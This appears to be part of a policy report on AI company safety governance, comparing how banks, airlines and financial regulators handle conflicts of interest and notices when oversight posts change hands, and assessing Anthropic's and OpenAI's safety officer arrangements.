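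In the same ruling, the CJEU accepted a German law that lets a company dismiss its data protection officer only for just cause, provided the law does not keep an officer with a conflict of interest in the post. A company that protects its safety officer from removal should therefore list an unresolved conflict of interest as a ground for dismissal. A chief executive could abuse this ground by giving the officer a conflicting duty and then removing them for having it. The rules should let the officer refuse new duties, and should require the company to take away the added duty before it considers removing the officer.

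### Chief risk officers at banks

A bank's chief risk officer is a closer equivalent to an AI safety officer. The role oversees how much risk the whole bank takes, often against the wishes of people who earn money by taking it.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, recommends in *Corporate governance* (2026) that a large bank's chief risk officer have duties distinct from those of other executives and not manage any business that brings in revenue. The guidelines rule out "dual hatting" in principle, so the chief operating officer, chief financial officer and chief auditor should not also serve as chief risk officer. The chief risk officer should report directly to the board or its risk committee and be able to meet them without executive directors present.

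Small banks may combine roles when they have too few people to separate them, but the roles should be compatible and should not weaken the bank's checks and balances. The Basel Committee gives the example of a chief risk officer who also leads on one area of risk.

EU law similarly requires the head of risk management to be an independent senior manager with distinct responsibility for that function (European Banking Authority [EBA], 2022). The EBA's *Consultation Paper on Guidelines on Internal Governance* (2025), a draft revision of its guidance, allows an exception for a bank that can show it is too small or simple to justify separate heads of risk management and compliance. The bank may put both functions under one senior person, but it must assess the conflicts of interest, deal with any it finds, document the decision and make sure that the person has enough time for the work.

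The draft allows no exception for internal audit, which a bank must not combine with any other control function. Auditors check the work of the risk and compliance teams, so someone who led both audit and one of those teams would be checking their own work. An AI company could adopt the same absolute rule for whoever reviews its compliance with its safety framework. Even the smallest company could follow it by hiring an outside reviewer.

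Pay can create a conflict of interest even when the roles look separate. Under the EBA's draft, the pay of risk and compliance staff should not depend on the performance of the activities they monitor. An AI safety officer whose bonus depends on a launch date has much the same conflict as one who runs the launch.

The Basel Committee's rule lists job titles, while the CJEU's test depends on what the job involves. A list of titles is easier to check, but a company can get around it by renaming a post. An AI company would therefore do best to define prohibited combinations of roles by function and give titles as examples.

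### Risk officers in the 2008 crisis

These rules are based on the assumption that an independent risk officer with high standing makes a bank safer. Risk officer arrangements varied widely among US banks going into the 2008 financial crisis, so researchers could examine part of that assumption.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They collected six facts about each company for every year from 1994 to 2009 and combined them statistically into one index. Four of the facts concerned the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether the officer had executive rank, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concerned the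 board's risk committee: whether any of its independent directors had experience in finance, and whether it met more often than the average committee.

The measure of risk was the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which was 4.7% for the average bank. Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had smaller falls in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans, higher profits relative to their assets and better share returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year went with lower risk in the next, even when comparing the same bank across years.

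An earlier version of the study, by Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), covered 74 banks and found that those with high scores in 2006 held fewer mortgage securities without government backing, the kind at the centre of the crisis. The later version also cites work by Keys and colleagues, who found fewer defaults on mortgages from lenders whose risk managers were paid a larger share of the total paid to top executives.

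The main doubt is whether the risk officers caused any of this. A cautious bank may both avoid risky loans and hire a strong risk officer, in which case the officer changes nothing. Some evidence points that way, since banks that did badly in Russia's 1998 financial crisis had weaker risk functions over the following decade than other banks, and so don't seem to have learned much from it. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of a permanent culture, but not the effect of a bank becoming more cautious and tightening everything at once. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded from further tests that such changes could not explain the whole result, though they conceded that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

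The study is also better evidence for giving a risk officer high standing than for keeping the role separate from other posts. Its index rises with the officer's rank and pay, but has no item for whether the officer held a second post. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, but even in 2009 fewer than half had one among their five best-paid executives. Much of the variation in scores before the crisis therefore probably came from how senior the officer was and how active the board committee was. Someone who wants the head of research to be the safety officer could cite the same results, since a head of research is usually senior and well paid.

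### The case for a combined post

One argument for letting a safety officer also run research is that an influential officer with a conflict of interest does more good than an independent one whom nobody consults. An officer who runs research may hear about a new ability weeks before it appears in a formal report, can order another test without asking anyone, and sits in the meetings that decide what the company trains next. A separate officer may first hear of a release when the announcement is already in draft.

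The claim about information is partly right. Much of what matters is informal, such as which results surprised the people who ran a test, and members of the research team pick this up without trying. But researchers may hesitate to bring bad news about a project to the person who runs it and decides on their promotion. A separate officer can have the right to see every test result and attend research meetings, which covers most of the formal information but probably not what people mention in casual conversation.

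The bank studies give some support to the idea that rank matters, but a company can give a separate safety officer high rank, good pay and a direct line to the board. Control of the research budget is only one source of authority, and it comes with a conflict of interest. A second post can also weaken an officer, because the chief executive sets the research budget and can cut it after an unwelcome refusal without changing the safety role or breaking any rule that protects it.

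Some chief risk officers at banks sit on the committee that approves large loans. This gives them early information, but they may later have to criticise a loan they helped approve. The Basel Committee reports that some banks prefer to give the officer only a veto, with no vote in favour. This partly resolves the conflict. An AI safety officer could sit in the meetings that plan training runs on the same terms. They would hear the arguments and could stop a plan, but would not have voted for the plans that went ahead.

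The worry that a company will ignore a separate officer is the most serious of these points. Ellul and Yerramilli's main alternative hypothesis was that banks appoint risk managers to satisfy supervisors and leave the real power with traders. Their results count against this being true of banks in general, but it may well be true of some. Across their sample, banks had a chief risk officer about 81% of the time, but one with executive rank only 40% of the time.

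When a company ignores a separate safety officer, the officer's refusal or warning and the decision that went against it leave evidence, and the board can ask why. When one person leads both research and safety, that person weighs the conflict privately. If they decide in favor of research, there is no recorded dissent for a successor or the board to find.

Combining roles also creates a conflict over time, which people who argue for it usually overlook. The weeks before a release are the busiest for both research and safety oversight. A head of research who does both jobs and is short of time will probably put off the safety file, because nobody is waiting for it.

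People who argue for combining posts often compare a powerful combined officer with a powerless separate one. If the separate officer has equal rank, full access and a veto, the combined officer's only remaining advantage is informal knowledge. But a board may be unwilling to grant all of that. If the realistic alternative is a junior manager whose title overstates their authority, the combined post could be the better of two poor options, provided someone else decides whenever the two roles conflict.

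### Three ways to write the limit

A company can bar one person from holding both posts in specified pairs, cap the number of posts one person may hold, or allow combinations only with the board's approval and public disclosure. Each rule protects against different losses.

| Rule | Losses it mainly prevents | What gets past it | Cost to a small company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on named pairs | Independence | Pairs that nobody listed; renamed posts | A senior hire, or a less expert officer |
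| Cap on the number of posts | Power to decide, knowledge | A conflict between two posts within the cap | Low with a cap of two, high with a cap of one |
| Board approval and disclosure | Visibility | Anything the board is willing to approve | A few hours a year |

Banning one person from holding certain pairs of roles also limits the damage when someone leaves, but only for the roles the ban names. A ban on combining the safety officer with the head of research would still let the officer chair the committee that advises them. That combination should be banned too, because the committee is supposed to give the officer a second opinion. In a developer with 30 employees, the head of research may be the only person who understands the tests well enough to judge them. The company would then have to hire another expert, which adds about 3% to its headcount and more than that to its payroll, or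 appoint a safety officer who depends on the head of research to explain the results.

A cap on how many roles one person can hold mainly limits how many posts fall vacant when that person leaves. It does little to prevent conflicts of interest, since a safety officer who also heads research holds only two posts. The invented company's oversight roles are an officer, a deputy and six committee members, so a cap of one requires eight people. With a cap of two, six people are enough if the officer and the deputy also sit on the committee, though the officer would then be voting on advice to themselves. A company can get around a cap by merging two posts under one title, so the cap should count duties in the safety framework rather than job titles.

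Board approval is the least burdensome option and adapts best to unusual cases, but its value depends on the board's independence. The directors of a small developer are often its founders and investors, who may want the release as much as the chief executive does. Disclosing the arrangement helps because outside evaluators and customers can then ask about it. The board should specify who decides when the two roles conflict, and its approval should expire after a year so that it has to review the arrangement.

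Three rules work better together than separately, and a reasonable version would ban the safety officer from any post that decides what the company trains or releases, limit everyone else to two oversight roles, and require board approval for any combination within that limit. At the smallest developers, the board could waive the ban for a year at a time, as bank regulators allow for small banks.

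However, company size is a poor guide to when that waiver should end. A small bank can usually do only limited damage, but a team of 30 could train a model with dangerous abilities. The waiver should therefore end when a model comes close to a risk threshold in the company's safety framework, even if few people work there.

A company is most likely to combine roles without much thought when one of them is vacant. If the safety officer leaves, the chief executive may ask the head of research to cover the job temporarily, and the company may never revisit the decision. A temporary combination should need the same approval as a permanent one and end on a fixed date.

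Limits on holding two posts at once don't cover someone who holds them one after the other. A former head of research who becomes the safety officer will have to review models they helped design. The Basel Committee notes that some banks rotate staff between business and risk roles, which helps each side understand the other better, but that risk managers should not oversee activities they used to run. An AI company could allow similar moves and have the deputy or a board member decide on any model the new officer worked on.

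## Notifying boards and regulators when a role changes hands

The mechanisms described so far can all lapse without anyone outside the company noticing. A deputy may resign and not be replaced, or a temporary combination of two posts may become permanent. A change-of-holder notice alerts a board or regulator to such changes. The notice doesn't fill an empty post, but its recipient can ask why the post is empty.

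The drafters of a notification rule must first choose who receives the notice. A board can question the chief executive the same day, though it may have approved the departure itself. A regulator is further removed from any dispute over the departure, but usually knows less and acts more slowly. The drafters must also set a deadline and decide whether the company has to give reasons, whether the departing holder may write to the recipient directly, and whether the recipient may object to the successor.

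The deadline matters a lot when a company releases models often. Suppose the invented company releases one every two months, and its safety officer leaves on a random day. If the company has 10 days to send the notice and uses all of them, a release will come before the notice about 16% of the time. With 30 days, that rises to 49%. If the company only has to mention the change in an annual review of its safety framework, a four-month vacancy has a one-in-three chance of including the review date, so most such vacancies would end before anyone outside heard of them.

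### Required managers at US airlines

US airlines must employ a full-time director of safety. The rule, *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), also requires a director of operations, a director of maintenance, a chief inspector and a chief pilot for each category of aircraft. The airline's manual must list each manager's name, duties and authority. The airline must notify its local Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) office within 10 days of any change or vacancy in these posts. The eCFR sets the same deadline for smaller operators, such as charter companies.

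The FAA's *Management Vacancies Under Sections 119.65 and 119.69* (2012), guidance for the agency's inspectors, says the airline's notice should identify the vacant post and explain how the airline is filling it. If the airline has already appointed someone, it should show that the person is qualified, for example by enclosing a résumé. An airline whose candidate lacks the required experience can ask for an exception, and one that thinks it can operate safely with fewer managers can ask the FAA to approve that.

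The regulations set no limit on how long a post may stay empty. In its 2012 guidance, the FAA called 10 to 60 days reasonable, based on industry practice. The guidance expired a year later, and the FAA planned to move its contents into the permanent inspectors' manual.

This notice is easy for an airline to send, and it gives an inspector a reason to ask questions while the post is still empty. But the regulation doesn't require the airline to explain the departure, and the departing manager has no part in the notice, so an airline that drove out its director of safety could send the same letter as one whose director retired. The notices also show how well the airline keeps its posts filled, but there is no comparison of accidents with and without the rule.

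The airline rule's most useful feature for AI regulation is its list of posts. An airline can't avoid the duty to notify by giving its director of safety another title, because the rule also covers "equivalent positions." A regulator that has never required companies to have a safety officer has no such post to list in a notification rule.

### Senior managers in UK finance

The FCA's rules, as updated on 24 April 2026, require UK financial firms to send a form within ten business days after an approved senior manager permanently leaves a post. This covers resignation, dismissal, retirement, death and a move to another job in the same firm, so a chief executive can't hide the removal of an awkward manager by promoting them elsewhere.

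A firm must tell the FCA sooner if it has dismissed or suspended the manager, or if the manager has resigned while under investigation. In these cases it must do so as soon as practicable, and within one business day where possible. It can telephone, but a voicemail message probably won't count.

If a manager is absent for more than 12 weeks, the firm must also report the absence within seven business days of the end of that period, and report the manager's return. If a manager keeps the post but their responsibilities change significantly, the firm must send the FCA a revised statement of responsibilities. These two rules would help an AI regulator spot an officer who is on indefinite leave, or one who still has the title but no longer does the work.

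The duty to report applies regardless of any exit agreement between the firm and the manager. The FCA tells firms not to sign agreements that conflict with this duty, and warns that failing to disclose relevant information may be a criminal offence. An AI company settling with a departing safety officer could similarly promise to stay silent with the press but not with the board or a regulator.

The FCA can refuse to approve a successor, but that may change. The UK Treasury plans to remove the pre-approval requirement from legislation and let the regulators write more flexible rules, according to Linklaters' *UK streamlines senior manager accountability processes*. Some changes to regulatory reporting took effect on 10 July 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SM&CR Phase 1 reforms* (2026).

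### Why Form 8-K would usually miss a safety officer

Companies listed in the United States report important events to investors on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. Item 5.02 of the form covers the arrival and departure of directors and certain officers.

*Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2024), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale, defines "principal officers" as the chief executive, president, chief financial officer, chief accounting officer and chief operating officer, or anyone doing similar work. A safety officer is none of these. Companies must also report the departure of "named executive officers", as Posner explained in *Reminder*, a note on a 2006 change to the rule. These are the executives whose pay the company had to disclose in its latest filing, so a safety officer would qualify only if they were among the best-paid.

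At most large companies, the named executives are the chief executive, the chief financial officer and at least three others, according to Davis Polk's *SEC proposes to significantly reduce executive compensation disclosure for many public companies*. In May 2026 the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), proposed cutting the total to three at many companies. Newly listed companies of any size would qualify for the lower total for at least five years, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Morrison & Foerster Discuss SEC Proposal Scaling Back Executive Compensation Disclosure* explains. Davis Polk thought final rules were possible by the end of 2026.

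Suppose the invented company lists its shares, and its safety officer is the fourth-best-paid executive. Under the existing rule, the company would have to report the officer's departure and its date, but not the reason. It wouldn't have to report the successor, because the duty to report appointments covers only principal officers and directors. Under the proposal, it probably wouldn't have to report the departure either.

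A company may also have no duty to report it when an officer who holds two posts gives up one of them. SEC staff say the duty applies when a named executive leaves the position listed in the company's last pay filing. If that filing lists someone as head of research, they could give up a second post as safety officer without triggering a report.

Other answers from the SEC's staff would be worth copying into a rule for AI companies. The reporting period starts when a director or officer gives notice of a decision to resign, even if the notice is oral or conditional, but not when they only discuss leaving. A company that takes the job's duties away from its chief operating officer must report a termination, even if the person keeps the title and stays on the payroll.

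### Departing directors and auditors

Item 5.02 requires more disclosure when a director resigns over a disagreement with the company. The company must describe the disagreement, list the committees the director sat on and publish any letter the director wrote about it. The director can reply to the company's account, and the company must file the reply within two business days of receiving it. Staff guidance in PwC's *Section 217 Item 5.02*, which cites a 2007 case against Hewlett-Packard, treats even an objection to how the board dealt with a suspected leaker as a disagreement that the company must disclose.

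This would cover a safety committee made up of the listed company's own directors, but not everyone who oversees safety at the leading developers. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and Anthropic's trustees sit outside its board. If either company listed its shares, a committee member or trustee who was not also a director of the listed company could resign in protest without any filing.

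The rule on outside auditors is an even better model, because auditors check the company's account of itself. When a listed company changes auditor, it must file a Form 8-K stating whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand again or was dismissed. WilmerHale warns that vaguer wording, such as "will no longer serve as", typically draws a query from the SEC's staff. The company must also report certain disagreements with the auditor from the previous two financial years and the period since. It must show the auditor what it has written, ask for a letter saying whether the auditor agrees, and publish that letter. If the auditor refuses to write one, the company should report the refusal.

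| Rule | Who hears | Deadline | Reasons | Departing holder's own account | Power to object to the successor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline managers (FAA) | Local FAA office | 10 days | No | No | Only over qualifications |
| UK senior managers (FCA) | FCA | 10 business days; about 1 after a dismissal or suspension | Yes, if they bear on the manager's fitness | No | Yes, the FCA normally approves successors |
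| Officers (Form 8-K) | Public | 4 business days | No | No | No |
| Directors who leave over a disagreement (Form 8-K) | Public | 4 business days | Yes | Yes | No |
| Auditors (Form 8-K) | Public | 4 business days | Yes, including recent disagreements | Yes | No |

A safety officer who has just lost a job may need a reference, and so has more reason to be guarded in a letter than an audit firm, which has other clients and can risk annoying one of them. The officer will write more freely to a board committee or regulator than for publication, and can include details about a model's weaknesses that nobody should publish.

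### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, places its strictest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries it out. The law doesn't require a developer to appoint a safety officer or to name one it already has.

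The developer does have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. It must also report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, to the office within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. It does not have to report the departure of the person who wrote the assessments as an incident.

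A change of holder could still become public if it counted as a "material modification" to the framework, because the company must publish such modifications, with its reasons, within 30 days. The law does not define the term (DLA Piper, 2025). But if a framework gives a duty to "the safety officer", the company can replace the officer without changing the text, so there is probably nothing to publish. If the company abolishes the post, it has to rewrite the text, and a court could reasonably call that change material if the officer used to approve releases.

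SB 53 also bars materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer follows its framework. A company would be taking a legal risk if it told the public that its safety officer approves every release when the post had been empty for three months. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. That exception might protect a company with an acting officer, but it would be harder to use if nobody was doing the job.

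A developer can also use SB 53 to bind itself. Its framework must explain how it revises the framework, including any events that trigger an update, and the developer could list the appointment of a new safety officer as a trigger. It could also promise to notify its board of the change within a day. Because the law requires the developer to comply with its own framework, breaking that promise could bring a civil penalty. The developer could delete the promise later, but it would probably have to publish the change and explain it.

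This also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague, since a company that hasn't promised to send notices can't break a commitment by sending one late. A short list of required notices in the law itself would remove that advantage.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amended act requires the same framework as SB 53. A new officer is therefore probably not a material change to a New York framework either.

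New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the statement should give the company's identity and contact details, plus information about its owners if it is privately held. A state official could learn from these items who owns the company but not who judges the safety of its models. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California requires.

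The gap may be easier to close in New York. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates a rulemaking office within the department, and the bill text has separate sections on developers' disclosures and on rulemaking. The office might be able to require developers to name their safety officer in the disclosure statement and to update it within ten days of a change. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so its staff are used to asking who is in charge of risk.

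### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter goes further than the state laws in assigning responsibilities. One commitment requires signatories to allocate responsibility across the organisation for overseeing how the company manages severe risks, owning those risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the company is doing it properly.

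The Code also describes an allocation that meets the commitment. Oversight goes to a board committee or another suitable independent body, and monitoring goes to a senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, who is not also responsible for research or product development. Neither state law has this kind of limit on combining roles, which the previous section discussed.

Signatories describe the allocation in their framework. They must give the EU's AI Office access to the full framework, and to each update, within five business days of confirming either. Each update must include a changelog explaining what changed and why. The deadline is short enough to be useful, but only if a change of role holder leads to an update.

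A change of personnel usually won't require a company to update its framework under the Code, because the company can meet the commitment by assigning responsibilities to posts and bodies. OpenAI's framework, for example, gives oversight for EU purposes to the board of its Irish subsidiary, so every director on that board could be replaced without any change to the text. But if a company moved the monitoring job to its head of research, it would have to rewrite the allocation or leave its framework inaccurate.

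### Bills before Congress

Three federal proposals pending in December 2026, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would each create a stronger regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). These powers would apply to models regardless of who holds a company's safety posts.

Both proposals would make a notice more valuable, however. Under the MONITOR Act, a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and the regulator would have good reason to ask whether the person who signed the safety assessment still worked there. The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would probably hear of a departure within days, but would need a formal right to talk to the departing officer and see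 their file.

Any of these bills could borrow from the aviation rule by requiring each developer to designate a safety officer and report any change of officer within ten days. The designation has to come first, because a developer without a designated officer would have no change to report.

### A notice rule for the invented company

Under the invented company's rule, the board, the regulator and the public could receive different amounts of information. Suppose the chief executive dismisses the safety officer on Friday 5 June. The board's secretary notifies the board's safety committee the same day, giving the reason, the name of the deputy who has taken over and a copy of the latest handover file. By 15 June, the company tells the regulator that it has dismissed the officer, names the acting officer and explains how it plans to fill the post. Within 30 days, the company adds the date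 of the change to the public page that describes the role.

The dismissed officer's final statement goes to the regulator as well as the committee. The company is not allowed to read it first or delay it while writing a reply.

The rule should require notice when the post gets a new holder, falls vacant, loses important duties or is abolished, and when its holder is absent for more than a few weeks. Otherwise the chief executive can remove the officer in whichever way doesn't require notice.

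The board should be able to reject a successor. The case for giving a regulator the same power is weaker. A government may want to use a company's models itself, or may be in a dispute with the company, and a veto would let it influence who judges the models' safety. Approval also takes time, as it has in UK finance, and could leave the post empty or filled by a stand-in. A narrower power to question a successor's qualifications, like the FAA's, carries less risk.

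### Privacy

A notice that gives the reason for a departure can reveal private matters such as illness, divorce or a harassment complaint. A public list of safety officers could also attract threats or help foreign spies decide whom to approach about a company's safeguards.

Most of the benefit of notifying the board and the regulator doesn't depend on publishing the details. The regulator needs to know whether the officer resigned, went on leave, moved or lost the job in a dispute, and if the officer is ill, "on leave" is enough. The company can give the board and the regulator the name and tell the public only that the post changed hands and when. SB 53 already exempts several kinds of report to the state from California's public-records law, and a legislature could exempt change-of-holder notices too.

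Confidentiality, though, makes it harder for outside researchers and journalists to spot a worrying pattern, such as three new safety officers in two years. They often notice such patterns before officials do. Publishing the date of each change would let them keep doing so while the other details stay confidential.

### Defamation

If a company reports that it dismissed an officer for misconduct and the allegation is false, the officer may sue. Lawyers will therefore prefer a notice that says the officer left to pursue other opportunities, which doesn't tell the reader why the officer left. The company may also agree to call a dismissal a resignation if the officer leaves quietly.

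Limiting the company to a few fixed terms, as in the auditor rule, reduces both problems. The company can prove that it dismissed someone, and it need not add an accusation. The UK rule also covers some negotiated exits, because it requires the same fast warning for a resignation during an investigation as for a dismissal. English and American law generally protect honest statements made to someone with a legitimate interest in them, even if they prove wrong, so a confidential explanation to a regulator carries less risk than a press release. A legal duty to give notice would strengthen that protection.

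The officer's letter could also defame someone or reveal a trade secret. Sending it only to the board and regulator limits the damage, and the company's reply puts its account on file.

### Notices that nobody reads

A regulator may file the notices without reading them, and a board may receive them among 200 pages of papers for a quarterly meeting. The company could then cite an unread notice as evidence that it had behaved properly.

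The volume of notices should be manageable. If, as before, people stay in a role for 18 months and finding a successor takes four, the invented company's eight oversight roles would produce about nine notices a year, counting departures and appointments separately. A regulator responsible for 12 such companies would receive about 105 a year, or two a week. One member of staff could read them all in less than half the week.

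Officials read some of these notices. Mondaq's *SEC Staff Comments on Director Resignation Form 8-K Timeliness* describes SEC staff questioning whether a company had reported a director's resignation on time. This is only one exchange, and it concerned the filing date more than the reasons for the resignation.

Requiring a response to the notice would do more than relying on diligent readers. The rules could require a director from the safety committee to speak to both the departing and the incoming officer within two weeks and record that the conversations took place. Until the conversations were recorded, the deputy would still need a board member's signature to approve a new model. The chief executive, who wants the next release, would then have a reason to make sure the committee read the notice.

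## Which mechanisms current safety frameworks adopt

California and New York leave AI developers largely free to decide how they staff their safety posts, so rules on deputies, terms and quorums exist mainly where a company has chosen to write them. Anthropic and OpenAI have published the rules for their main oversight roles, but neither company's rules fully adopt any of the six mechanisms. Anthropic's include parts of four, and OpenAI's include parts of two. For example, Anthropic gives staff a second person to complain to, and OpenAI sets one-year terms for its Safety Advisory Group. Both companies wrote much more about how a decision normally proceeds than about what happens when the decision-maker has left.

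Other developers, such as Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, have their own frameworks and may have made different choices, so the results for Anthropic and OpenAI don't describe the whole industry.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic committed to appointing an RSO in its first policy, in 2023, and repeated the commitment in the next three versions, according to Williams and Freund. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic promises to "maintain the position". This protects the post fairly well, because to abolish it Anthropic would have to get the board's approval for a new version of the policy and publish that version by the day it took effect.

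The person in the post has no such protection. The policy sets no term of office for the RSO and no rule on who appoints or dismisses them.

The RSO has six listed duties. If the post were empty, very few of them could pass to anyone else under the policy.

| The RSO's duty | Who else can act under the policy |
| --- | --- |
| Proposing changes to the policy | Nobody; the chief executive and the RSO propose them together |
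| Approving development and release decisions | The chief executive also approves, but nobody can stand in for the RSO |
| Reviewing major contracts for consistency with the policy | Nobody named |
| Overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether it has enough resources | Nobody named |
| Receiving reports of noncompliance | At least one executive who does not report to the RSO |
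| Interpreting the policy | Nobody named |

Handling complaints is the only duty with a back-up. Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously or by name, to the RSO or to an executive outside the RSO's reporting line. The executive's independence is useful because someone who worked for the RSO might leave at the same time or take the RSO's side. Anthropic also updates its board on these reports every quarter and promptly tells it about any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk. A new RSO could ask the board for past updates to find open cases.

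Contract review is probably the easiest duty to drop without anyone noticing. If nobody approves a release, the launch team will ask why, but a partnership agreement that nobody checked against the safety policy looks the same as one that the RSO read and accepted.

The gap in approvals would become apparent sooner. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which explains the dangers of its models and whether the benefits justify them. Internal experts draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the RSO then give final approval. If the RSO's post is empty for four months, as in the earlier calculations, and reports are due every three months, at least one deadline will fall within the vacancy. If reports are due every six months, the chance of this is two in three. If a deadline did fall within the vacancy, Anthropic would have to appoint an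 acting officer, delay the report or let the chief executive approve it alone, and the policy doesn't specify which.

It also doesn't settle disagreements between the chief executive and the RSO. If both must agree, the RSO can block a report. But if the chief executive can replace the RSO, the chief executive could end the deadlock by doing so.

A Risk Report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as well as the RSO, when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger from other companies' models. This would make it harder for a chief executive to push a report past a newly appointed RSO, because two more bodies would examine the decision.

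Anthropic has a sturdier design for one narrow decision, whether to commission an outside review. It must do so when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each judge whether such information is missing, so if one post is empty, the other three can still trigger the review. Anthropic could use the same approach for other protective steps, such as ordering another test, because letting several people each demand more caution does little harm.

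### Dissents and records at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy has no formal dissent process, but staff criticism does reach people who can question a decision. After approving a Risk Report, the chief executive and the RSO must promptly send the board and the trust their decision, the report and the internal feedback on it.

This is weaker than the NRC's process for nuclear staff. Nobody has to answer a critic in writing, and critics don't have to state what evidence would change their minds. The two people who overruled the criticism also forward it to the board, which depends on them to send all of it.

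The policy doesn't require a handover briefing, but a new RSO could learn a good deal from past Risk Reports. Each report must cover how the company's safeguards have changed since the last one, which powerful models it began using internally in the meantime, and which safety goals it missed. A new RSO who read the reports in order would see how the company's view of a risk developed.

Many employees also see the evidence, which reduces dependence on one person. Anthropic shares the complete reports with at least 200 staff. It had promised them to everyone with regular clearance until July 2026, when it narrowed the group because some information was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. Staff outside the group still receive a version with minimal redactions.

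Risk Reports probably won't include concerns the RSO investigated and dropped, or promises made to an evaluator by phone. They may also omit how the RSO interpreted unclear policy wording. Anthropic makes the RSO responsible for "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" but does not require the RSO to record those judgments.

The July changelog is a good model for such a record. Anthropic had to decide whether AI has crossed its threshold for automated research if overall progress is steady but would have slowed sharply without AI tools. The company decided that it has not, because the threshold is meant to capture progress that feeds on itself and speeds up, and in this case the trend could just continue. A new officer can find the question, the answer and the reason in one paragraph. But the policy requires a changelog only for changes to its text, so it would not have required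 any record if the RSO had settled the same question without changing the wording.

### The change of officer in 2024

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-founder, succeeded Sam McCandlish as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, according to Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). McCandlish, the chief technology officer and also a co-founder, had held the post for about a year.

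The company handled several parts of this well. It publicly named both men and their other jobs, which is most of what a change-of-holder notice should contain. McCandlish stayed on as chief technology officer, so Kaplan could still ask him questions. In the same announcement, Anthropic described where it had fallen short of the policy during McCandlish's year, such as finishing one set of tests three days late and not making clear how to record changes to provisional tests. UK financial firms must give a new senior manager this kind of information but don't have to publish it.

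Anthropic announced Kaplan's appointment as Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) near the end of an article about the new version of its policy, and the current text doesn't require it to announce the next change. The policy also doesn't name the RSO, so readers can't use it to check whether Kaplan still holds the post.

Version 2.0 of the policy took effect on the day of the handover and gave the RSO more duties. The new text may have made the handover easier by settling some old questions about wording, but it probably also complicated the handover, because McCandlish's experience with the first version was a less reliable guide to the second.

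Anthropic also advertised for a Head of Responsible Scaling, who would coordinate the many teams that carry out the policy. Someone in that job would be a natural deputy because they would know the files and attend the main reviews. But the announcement gave the post no power to approve anything in the RSO's absence, and version 3.4 of the policy doesn't mention the post. In the terms used earlier, this person would be a delegate.

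Both known officers combined the role with a senior technical post. The test that the EU's top court applied to data protection officers would probably rule out this arrangement if the chief science officer helps decide what the company trains. The argument for combining the roles is that a company is unlikely to ignore a co-founder. But if that co-founder leaves, the company loses its safety officer and a technical leader at once.

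Anthropic sets much stricter independence rules for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports than for its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who approves the same reports and can be a co-founder running research. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also cannot have a family member, romantic partner or housemate at the company. Anthropic aims to avoid reviewers whose income depends entirely on AI companies continuing to hire them.

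The two roles need different rules because an RSO must have daily access to the company's work and is paid by the company, so an RSO can't be as independent as an outside reviewer. The company could still bar the RSO from deciding which models to train, or give the decision to someone else when the RSO's two jobs conflict.

### Turnover on the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has clearer rules on terms than the company has for its officer. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* provides for five trustees who serve one-year terms and elect future trustees.

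Four of the five original trustees have left since 2023. By late October 2026 the trust consisted of its original chair, Neil Buddy Shah, with Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. The fifth seat was empty. With one in five remaining after about three years, the original trustees left at about 40% a year. Five people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the rate is higher than the 30% used earlier for the invented company's committee.

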